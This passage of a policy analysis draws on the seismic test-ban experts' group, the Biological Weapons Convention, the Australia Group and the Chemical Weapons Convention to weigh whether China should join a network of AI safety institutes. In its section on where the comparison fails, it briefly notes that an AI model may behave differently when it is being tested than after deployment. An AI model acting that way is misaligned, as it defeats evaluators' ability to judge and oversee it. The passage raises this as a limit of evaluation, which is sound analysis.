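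International data centres would combine the reports and estimate where and when each event happened. Governments would then decide for themselves whether each one was a bomb. This made cooperation easier because no country had to accept a foreign body's verdict. The later test ban treaty kept the same division of labour.

The group worked by consensus but kept disagreements from blocking its reports. Everyone agreed on the main text of its third report (Conference on Disarmament, 1984), and the appendices summarise national studies, some of them reflecting only one country's view. Each of the group's five study groups had two leaders, and three of these pairs combined a Western scientist with one from the Soviet bloc: a Canadian with an East German, a West German with a Czechoslovak, and a Norwegian with a Bulgarian.

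The practical problems were often mundane. The stations sent their Level I data over the telecommunication system that weather services used. In a first trial in 1980, with fourteen countries, many transmissions lost messages, and some centres received the same message more than once. Twenty-one countries took part in the next trial, but the list given to the weather organisation omitted two of them, so most messages from those two did not circulate. These faults are like the answer-extraction error that lowered Singapore's arithmetic score in the AI network's pilot. Both kinds would have been hard to find without a joint exercise.

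The group then ran three global tests, which the table summarises from Ringdal and colleagues.

| Test | Countries | What they exchanged | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 37 | Basic readings from 75 stations | Moscow, Stockholm, Arlington (near Washington) |
| 1991 | 34 | Readings and full recordings from 60 stations | The same three and Canberra |
| 1995–2000 | 60 by the end | Continuous data from the main stations, more on request | Arlington only |

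So an American and a Soviet centre were analysing the same data in 1984, during one of the worst periods of the Cold War. That year the Conference on Disarmament could not agree on a mandate for a committee to consider a test ban, according to *Conference on Disarmament ends work for 1984*. The technical work could continue because it did not commit any country to a ban.

That independence was controversial. At the March 1986 session, some delegations said the group's work was "organically linked" with progress towards a treaty, while others thought treaty politics were outside its technical responsibilities (Conference on Disarmament, 1986). The group kept working without settling the question. If a member of the AI network wanted to discuss limits on AI development, it would probably start the same argument.

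### How China came in

China took its seat at the disarmament conference, then called the Committee on Disarmament, in 1980 but was not immediately active in the experts' group. It did not take part in the February 1983 session (Committee on Disarmament, 1983). The March 1984 report lists China as "participating as observer". By March 1986 China was listed as an ordinary participant, but not yet among the countries that had presented national research.

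Chinese experts visited the Norwegian seismic centre NORSAR for the first time that September. They had seen Norwegian presentations in Geneva and wanted to see the instruments and data-processing methods. By August 1991 China was among the countries that had presented research, according to a progress report to the Conference on Disarmament. In 1996, during the third global test, another report to the conference noted that China had begun to supply supplementary data, along with Bulgaria and Hungary.

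China took about twelve years to go from observing the experts' group to supplying it with data. No available record explains why it began as an observer or how its officials discussed joining. The sequence closely resembles the partial membership that Adan and colleagues proposed for the AI network. The important difference is that the experts' group was open to every member of the conference, so China could take a larger role when it wanted to and did not need the Americans to upgrade its status.

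The group published its basic design of stations, rapid communication and data centres in 1978, and Ringdal and colleagues say that this became the basis of the monitoring system now in use. China had no part in the 1978 report, but it later supplied data and signed the treaty that adopted the system. This is evidence against the claim that China will reject methods it did not help to write, though it is not conclusive, because China had more than a decade to study and influence the details before it signed.

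### From data exchange to a treaty

Negotiations on a Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would also cover underground explosions, began in January 1994. The negotiators' mandate required them to take the experts' work into account, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation. By then, seismic monitoring was the best developed of the system's four monitoring technologies. Ringdal (1996) credited this largely to the expert group. He was judging his own work, having been the group's scientific secretary for twenty years, but the other three networks were much less developed at the start.

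*China and the CTBT Negotiations*, from CISAC, a research centre at Stanford University, calls the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) talks the first important multilateral disarmament negotiations in which China took part from beginning to end. The Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996) reports that China, like France, had domestic reasons to prevent agreement before 1996. China carried out six nuclear tests during the talks, the last in July 1996, and then announced a moratorium.

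The experts' group did not restrain China's testing. It gave governments a way to verify a test ban, but for most of the group's twenty years they did not want one.

The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, and China signed it on the day it opened for signature. The treaty has never come into force, because 44 named countries must ratify it first and several have not, including China and the United States. Its monitoring system works anyway, and detected the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998 and all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017, although none of those countries had signed.

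China still takes part. In October 2024 it co-hosted a workshop in Beijing for nearly 100 experts from more than 60 countries, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *2024 National Data Center Workshop Opens in Beijing* (2024). But participation has not ended suspicion. WTOP, an American news station, reports that a US official has accused China of carrying out a nuclear test at its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020, which China denies. The official cited a small seismic event recorded by a monitoring station in neighbouring Kazakhstan, so the two governments can at least argue about a recording that neither of them made.

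### An American misreading

A dispute from the 1980s shows what evaluators can gain by testing together. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. American officials suspected for years that the Soviets were cheating, because the seismic waves from their test site in Kazakhstan looked too strong.

Much of the difference came from the rock under the test sites. The ground at the American site in Nevada absorbs a large part of an explosion's energy, while the older, more stable rock in Kazakhstan lets more of it through. In 1988 each country exploded a bomb of similar size while scientists from the other country measured it at the site. A Norwegian station recorded a magnitude of 5.1 for the American explosion and 6.9 for the Soviet one. Ringdal and colleagues explain that an estimate based on another kind of seismic wave,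 which Norwegian scientists had been using to estimate Soviet yields, was consistent with the treaty limit.

Anyone who compared only the usual magnitudes would have thought the Soviet bomb was far larger. Similarly, someone could mistakenly conclude that a Chinese model is much safer or more dangerous than an American one because the two teams used different elicitation. Published guidance reduces that risk, but in the nuclear case it took measurements at both sites to convince both governments. This is probably the strongest support from nuclear history for a joint test with a Chinese institution.

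The 1988 explosions do not show that a similar test for AI must happen inside the network of safety institutes. They were a bilateral project outside the experts' group, and they came when Gorbachev was already seeking better relations with Washington.

### What each side can claim

The table gives the answers to the four questions, with the AI network added for comparison.

| Agreement | Could an outsider defeat its purpose alone? | Did China join? | Did it verify? | What did it ask of members? |
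|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | No | No, but it stopped atmospheric tests in 1980 | No | Restraint |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | In single cases, such as Pakistan | In 1992, with the rank of a nuclear power | Only in non-nuclear states | Restraint |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Yes, if it could supply the same goods | In 2004, as its nuclear trade grew | No | Restraint in exports |
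| INF Treaty | Not at first; more so as China built missiles | No | Yes, until 2001 | Restraint |
| Seismic experts' group | No | In stages from about 1984 | No, but it designed a way to | Knowledge |
| AI network | No sign of it so far | No | No | Knowledge |

Supporters of Chinese membership can argue that states outside nuclear agreements have done real damage, above all in Pakistan, and that rivals have shared technical data for decades without trusting each other. They can also argue that China usually became more cooperative after joining such agreements.

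Supporters of the network's current membership can reply that nearly all of these agreements started without China and achieved something before it joined. If the founders had waited for China, there would have been more radioactive fallout and probably more nuclear powers. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also shows that a late member can gain a veto while continuing the conduct that other members objected to.

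Several of the changes in behaviour fit the claim that other channels matter more. A court case helped move French tests underground, and American threats and offers of trade preceded China's promises of 1996 and 1997. In those cases a government or a court could offer or demand something that mattered to the state concerned, which a network of AI evaluators can't do.

### Did joining change China?

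China's nuclear conduct improved during the years when it joined most of these bodies, but that does not show that one caused the other. From the late 1970s, its leaders were opening the economy, looking for foreign technology and trying to earn respect in international institutions. A government with those aims would probably have joined more agreements and sold fewer dangerous goods.

In *Social States* (2008), Alastair Iain Johnston argued that taking part in international institutions changed how Chinese diplomats behaved, partly because they came to care about how others saw them. One of his main cases is the test ban treaty, which China signed despite having tested far fewer weapons than the United States or Russia. Evan Medeiros, in *Reluctant Restraint* (2007), gave more weight to American pressure and incentives as reasons China tightened its controls on nuclear and missile exports.

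Both explanations can be true. American pressure explains the timing of China's 1996 promise about Pakistan fairly well, because the promise came within months of the dispute over the magnets. It explains less about China's slow advance in the seismic group, where nobody was threatening sanctions and the visible benefits were technical knowledge and a say in the design.

France is a useful comparison because it also joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. In the 1970s it agreed to sell Pakistan a plant for extracting plutonium, but it backed out under American pressure in 1978, fourteen years before joining the treaty. However, France had been in the Nuclear Suppliers Group since 1975, so this example doesn't cleanly separate the effect of membership from that of American pressure.

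This uncertainty makes timing important for the AI network. If Chinese institutions change their testing methods before they join, membership will explain little of that change.

### Where the comparison fails

In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of the British think tank Chatham House responded that year with a commentary, *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*. Much of the disagreement is about what an inspector could count.

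A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either takes large, expensive facilities. Inspectors can weigh the material and seal the containers. Once an AI model exists, nothing about it is both as scarce and as easy to track, because its weights are a file that anyone who has it can copy. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker looked instead at the thousands of specialised chips used to train the largest models. He concluded that, with enough preparation, verifying limits on such training might be no harder than the problems that nuclear inspectors have managed. But he was considering agreements that limit development, and counting chips would not help the network check whether two teams had tested a model in the same way.

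The Soviet and American governments owned the missiles they agreed to destroy, but companies build most advanced AI. The Chinese and American governments would be negotiating about models they don't own, though both have shown that they can put pressure on the companies that do. Seismologists could also record a nuclear explosion without a company's permission, but evaluators need it to test an unreleased model.

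This makes Chinese AI harder to monitor from outside than Chinese nuclear tests. A large underground explosion produces a seismic signal whether or not the government responsible has joined any agreement. Outsiders can similarly detect a model when its weights are published, but a model kept inside the company may give them no signal.

The seismologists also had a clearer target than AI evaluators do. They argued about the size and location of explosions, but everyone agreed what a nuclear explosion was. AI evaluators have not settled which dangers to test for first, or whether political content is one of them. The experts' group could also work slowly. It ran its first global test eight years after it was founded, and in that time several generations of AI models would be released and replaced.

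Rock also behaves the same way whether or not anyone is recording it, but an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. Two teams could therefore use identical methods, get identical scores and both be wrong about what the model will do after the test.

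## Biological weapons agreements that included or left out key states

Nuclear history mostly shows what states do when they stay outside an agreement. The biological agreements add two cases missing from that history. The Soviet Union helped write the ban on biological weapons, joined it at the start, and then ran the largest known biological weapons programme. The Australia Group, a supplier group for chemical and biological goods, has operated since 1985 without admitting China. The four questions asked about the nuclear agreements apply to both cases.

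Biology, like AI, is also harder to inspect than nuclear weapons. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can grow them for a weapon. Inspectors can't rely on measuring the amount of material, as they can with plutonium, because a small seed culture can become a stockpile within weeks.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. Its 189 members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons, and never to help anyone else get them. The convention bans any agent held in "types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, rather than listing forbidden germs. A laboratory may therefore keep anthrax to develop a vaccine, but only in amounts which that purpose justifies.

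The convention has no inspectors because the governments that negotiated it did not insist on them. Richard Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because his advisers thought germs were unreliable weapons for a country that already had nuclear ones. An early British draft would have let the UN investigate alleged use. But the Soviet Union opposed foreign inspection, and the identical drafts that it and the United States submitted in August 1971 gave members only a right to complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

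Only Russia has used that right. In 2022 it accused the United States of running biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, without good evidence, and asked the Council to investigate. China alone voted with Russia, and the proposal failed.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet government founded Biopreparat in April 1974, two years after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Officially a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines, it ran research institutes for the military and factories that could switch from civilian products to weapons. It employed 30,000 to 40,000 people, and some estimates for the whole programme, including the army's own laboratories, reach about 60,000. Its scientists engineered bacteria to resist antibiotics. Ken Alibek, who once ran a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, said the plant alone could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in ten months of war.

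Alibek became Biopreparat's second-in-command and left for the United States in 1992. Much of what outsiders know about the programme's size comes from him and a few other insiders, so the figures are rough, but its timing is clearer. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, traces Soviet work on germ weapons back to the 1920s but dates its great expansion to the two decades after 1970. The Soviet Union was a signatory of the ban for nearly all of that period.

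Soviet leaders may have broken the convention partly because they thought the Americans were cheating too. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, wrote in 2000 that US intelligence had used double agents to feed Moscow false information about secret American weapons work. If he is right, the deception may have encouraged the Soviet programme that the convention was meant to prevent. Inspectors could have shown Moscow that the American programme had ended.

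### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 68 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected an accident at a weapons plant and raised the matter in March 1980, but it had no way to send inspectors.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade Nixon to give up biological weapons, found the Soviet explanation plausible for years. He changed his mind after he was able to work in the city in 1992 and 1993. His team traced where the victims had been on 2 April. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres downwind from the laboratory. Livestock had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away. In their 1994 paper in *Science*, Meselson and his colleagues estimated that the spores released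 could have weighed less than a gram.

A capable, independent scientist got the answer wrong when he worked from outside with the documents and doctors that Moscow chose to show him. Foreign evaluators of an unreleased model depend on its developer in much the same way.

### Russia's admission and the visits that followed

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a programme about ten times as large as Western intelligence had thought. The British and American governments then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev to end it. In 1992 his successor, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme, ordered it to stop, and said publicly that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Russia also declared to the UN that it and the Soviet Union had worked on offensive biological weapons from 1946 until March 1992.

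In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to open their sites to one another. British and American teams visited four non-military sites in Russia in late 1993 and early 1994, and Russian teams made return visits, some to American sites owned by the drug company Pfizer. Military laboratories were supposed to come next, but the three governments never agreed on the rules for visiting them. By the mid-1990s the arrangement had collapsed, and Russia's main military biological laboratories have stayed closed to foreign inspectors. According to an American bill published on govinfo, the State Department concluded in 2021 that Russia still "maintains an offensive BW [biological weapons] program", which Russia denies.

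This history counts against the idea that including a rival improves its conduct. The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that keep the official treaty documents, the highest standing the convention offers, and it cheated the whole time it was a member. A defector, rather than any procedure in the convention, exposed the cheating.

But leaving the Soviet Union out would not have stopped the programme either. Because it was a member, London and Washington could accuse Gorbachev of breaking a promise, much as American diplomats could when a Chinese company sold magnets to Pakistan. Membership also gave Yeltsin a commitment to return to.

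### How the protocol talks ended

In 1991 the members asked a group of experts to study possible ways to verify compliance with the convention, and in 1995 they began negotiating a protocol to add verification measures. By spring 2001 the chair, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a compromise text. Under it, members would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, accepted visits to them, and faced investigations if another member accused them of a violation.

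On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft and said further changes could not save it. He argued that it would not catch cheaters, because a weapons laboratory could hide its work or pass it off as legitimate research. He also said it would put American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk. The other governments did not continue without the United States, and the talks ended.

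The American objection had some basis. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq had far greater powers than the protocol would have given anyone, yet Iraq denied until July 1995 that it had had an offensive biological programme. The inspectors disproved the denial partly by showing that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, a nutrient for bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. But the case can equally well support inspection, since the inspectors did eventually find the truth. It also shows how useful suppliers' records can be.

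Developing countries had long objected to the Australia Group's export controls, which became a major point of contention in the talks, according to *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025). But the decisive refusal came from the United States, which had the world's largest biotechnology industry. Its companies worried about protecting their secrets, as AI developers do now.

### Five days left in Geneva

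In 2022 the convention's members set up a working group to try again. It covers seven subjects, including verification, and decides by consensus. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) reports that the group failed to adopt a final report in December 2025 and that the chair announced another session for February 2026.

The group met again in August 2026. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a daily account by the British researcher Richard Guthrie, reports that delegates refused to approve in the formal meeting paragraphs they had accepted informally. The chair told them to go home and think about whether they wanted to be serious. By the end, delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5 per cent of the text, but those agreements lapse if the full report fails.

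The remaining disputes include whether any verification arrangement could be legally binding, which the United States raised questions about. Iran and Russia had objected in recent sessions to the report's general direction. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The group has five working days left, from 7 to 11 December, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. If it succeeds, its report would establish two mechanisms, one for scientific and technological advice and one for international cooperation and assistance. The report would only start another working group to discuss verification and would not itself introduce laboratory inspections.

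A smaller dispute in August may be more relevant to the AI network. The draft report mentioned the Tianjin biosecurity guidelines, which are principles for scientists' codes of conduct. Tianjin University developed them with Johns Hopkins University and an international association of science academies. The United States proposed deleting the sentence. China replied that an earlier draft had said "endorse" and that it could accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". Guthrie gives no reason for the American position, which may have had nothing to do with the guidelines' origin. Still, delegates spent scarce time on how favorably to mention a voluntary document named after a Chinese city, the kind of delay that opponents of Chinese membership in the AI network expect.

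### China inside the convention

China joined the Biological Weapons Convention in November 1984, two months after France. Like the nuclear treaties of the 1960s, the convention had started without two of the five recognised nuclear powers. France's absence made little practical difference because it had banned biological weapons by national law in 1972.

The United States says that China broke the convention after joining. In 2022, the State Department claimed that China had carried out offensive work until 1987, about three years after it joined, and had not fully disclosed that work (The Washington Times, 2022). The department also said that Chinese officials had refused, for the second year in a row, to meet American officials about its concerns. It said in 2024 that China's military was studying marine toxins (The Washington Times, 2024), and in 2025 that the military was using AI in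 research on germs and toxins with possible military uses (The Washington Times, 2025).

China has long responded that it has never developed, produced or stockpiled biological weapons and has always met its obligations. Chinese officials also point out that the United States blocked the verification protocol, and have demanded that it open its military laboratories.

The American claims about China are weaker than those about Russia. The State Department accuses Russia of having an offensive programme now, but only raises concerns about Chinese research with "potential" applications. Defensive research on toxins can look like offensive research to outsiders. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised an earlier edition of the annual report for offering little evidence, although that criticism was general and not about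 biology. American officials were right about a secret programme at Sverdlovsk, but wrong when they told the Security Council in 2003 that Iraq had mobile germ laboratories. Without inspections, outsiders can't tell whether the concerns about China are justified.

That uncertainty makes it impossible to say whether joining improved China's conduct. In October 2026 China joined Russia and 16 other states in asking the UN secretary-general to review the procedure for investigating alleged use of chemical and biological weapons, whose principles date from 1990 (Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026), from a Russian state outlet). The procedure lets the UN send investigators without a Security Council vote. A review could modernise it or make it harder to use, and the published extract from the statement doesn't show which the signatories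 want.

### How the Australia Group works

In the 1980s, UN investigators found that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran. Western companies had sold Iraq some of the ingredients and equipment. In 1985, fifteen states and the European Commission began meeting to coordinate their export controls, and Australia chaired the meetings. The group added biological goods in the early 1990s. Its members now include 42 states and the EU, but not China or Russia.

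The group has no treaty, and its members apply its rules through their own laws. Their five common lists cover chemical ingredients, chemical equipment, biological equipment, human and animal pathogens, and plant pathogens. Companies need a licence to export a listed item.

If German officials refuse a German company a licence to sell a large fermenter to a buyer they distrust, they notify the other members. If a French company then gets the same order, the group's "no undercut" rule requires French officials to consult the Germans before approving it. Members can also block an unlisted item if they think the buyer will use it for weapons. They meet once a year, usually in Paris, to revise the lists and exchange information about suspicious buyers.

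To join the Australia Group, a country must make, export or tranship goods on the group's control list, enforce controls on every listed item, belong to both the biological and chemical weapons conventions, and keep the group's exchanges confidential. Existing members decide on applications by consensus. Only Mexico and India have joined since 2007.

A state can also declare on its own that it follows the group's guidelines and lists. Nobody votes on the declaration or verifies it. The group introduced this option in 2014, and only Kazakhstan has used it. Brockmann suggests that other states may see it as second-class membership. The proposed associate status for China in the AI network would have the same problem.

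### How the group's lists reached China

The group publishes its lists and urges all states to adopt them, as a WTO guide notes. China has never made a declaration like Kazakhstan's, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American organisation. It has still adopted much of the lists' content.

At that time the Australia Group's lists included about twenty chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention did not cover. China began to control ten of them in 1998. In October 2002 it issued export regulations and a control list for dual-use biological agents and equipment, as well as new rules on chemicals and chemical equipment. A 2005 Chinese government white paper described the country's biological and chemical lists as basically the same as the Australia Group's. China thus came to follow most of the group's rules without joining it.

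That was the Chinese government's own description, and a list does not show how strictly customs officers apply it. The group has also changed its lists since 2005, so the match may no longer be close.

The group's published lists made it easy for China to adopt similar controls, but China did so because of American pressure and the prospect of trade. The United States had punished Chinese companies over alleged sales to Iran, including sales of items related to biological weapons, according to NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats. The 1998 change came around the time of a summit with Bill Clinton. China was also trying to show that it was a responsible trading partner.

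### China's campaign at the United Nations

China adopted rules similar to those of the export control groups but still did not accept the groups themselves. In 2021, 2022 and 2024, it sponsored UN General Assembly resolutions on "international cooperation on peaceful uses", which many states understood as an attack on the groups. The complaint is that a few countries choose their own members and decide what technology everyone else may buy. This resembles China's objection to "small circles" in AI.

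No member of the Australia Group has voted for any of the three resolutions, though some have abstained, including India on all three. Kazakhstan voted for all three even though it had declared that it would follow the group's lists, which suggests that a government can find the group's rules useful and still resent the group.

Brockmann thinks the resolutions drew support from developing countries' older grievances about sanctions and refused licences. He expects the criticism to increase suspicion of export control groups, but so far it has not forced the Australia Group to admit China or give up its lists. The same dispute has spread to the convention's working group in Geneva, where trade restrictions are perhaps the hardest subject.

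### What the group lost by leaving China out

The most direct problem with China's absence from the Australia Group is that Chinese companies may sell what members refuse to. If Germany denies an export licence for a fermenter, China is not told and has no duty to consult anyone before allowing a similar sale. China now has a large chemical and biotechnology industry, so this gap is more serious than it was in 1985. The alleged sales to Iran are the kind of harm to expect, but membership might not have prevented them, since China kept building reactors in Pakistan after it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

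Exclusion has also reduced the group's legitimacy somewhat, as the UN votes show. The practical effect is hard to judge, because the group's standards have spread anyway, with help from the Security Council. In 2004 the Council, with China voting in favour, required every state to have export controls, and most countries that have introduced them since then use some version of the group's lists.

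The Australia Group has, however, been able to keep making decisions. Brockmann finds that it has agreed on changes to its control lists more consistently than the other export control groups. All of the others include Russia, and the war in Ukraine has hampered them since 2022. China has also blocked India from joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group since 2016, while the Australia Group, which does not include China, admitted India in 2018.

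But the group has had no major reform in ten years, and Brockmann notes that some observers had expected more from such like-minded governments. China's absence has probably weakened the group's control over some individual sales, but it has not stopped the group from setting the standard, even for China.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 members, including China from the start. Its inspections have not ended cheating, but they have made it harder to do and easier to prove. Inspectors confirmed the destruction of all the stockpiles that members had declared, the last of them in 2023, but undeclared weapons are harder to deal with. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American attack and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but its declaration was incomplete and its forces used chemical weapons again. After Bashar al-Assad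 fell in December 2024, the new government let inspectors return. Syria had declared 26 sites, and more than 100 others may have been involved, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* records that a further 42 munitions were destroyed only in August 2026. In November the British government called Russia the gravest threat to the convention, citing its use of nerve agents and of riot-control chemicals in Ukraine (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*).

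The table puts the four questions to the three agreements.

| Agreement | Could an outsider defeat its purpose alone? | Did China join? | Did it verify? | What did it ask of members? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | In principle, but the worst known violator was a member | In 1984 | No | Restraint |
| Australia Group | In single cases, by selling what members refuse | No, but it adopted similar lists | No | Restraint in exports |
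| Chemical Weapons Convention | In single cases, such as Syria before 2013 | At the start, in 1997 | Yes, mainly of what members declare | Restraint |

### What carries over to the AI network

The Soviet case shows that joining an agreement does not ensure good conduct when nobody can check compliance. This is a problem for the argument that bringing China into the network would make its developers behave better. Because the network's members verify nothing, Chinese membership alone would be weak evidence that a Chinese model was safe.

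The comparison is limited because a forum for exchanging test methods has no ban to violate. The Soviet Union gained a military advantage, or thought it did, by secretly keeping weapons that others had given up. The closest equivalent for a Chinese institute in the network would be reporting false scores, which other members could check if the model was open-weight. The Soviet case is therefore a poor argument for keeping China out of joint tests, but a much better one against any future agreement to limit AI development that relies on trust, whoever belongs to it.

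The Australia Group gives supporters of the network's current membership a stronger argument. China adopted the group's rules despite being excluded from it, because the rules were public and China had reasons to want them. The network also publishes its guidance, and British test software has already reached Shanghai. The network could also copy the Australia Group's arrangement with Kazakhstan and invite any institute to declare that it follows the published guidance. The United States would not have to approve China's declaration, though China might consider making one demeaning.

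But export lists are easier to copy than test methods. An official can read a list and add a chemical to it, whereas evaluators can follow the same written guidance and still get different scores, as the network's members found in their first joint test. China also had an incentive to copy the lists because the United States could sanction its companies or sell them more technology, leverage that the network lacks.

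The other difficulty is that guidance on testing AI agents could be out of date within a year or two. China's main biological export rules came seventeen years after the Australia Group first met, but the delay did not make the group's lists useless because the ingredients of nerve gas hardly changed in that time.
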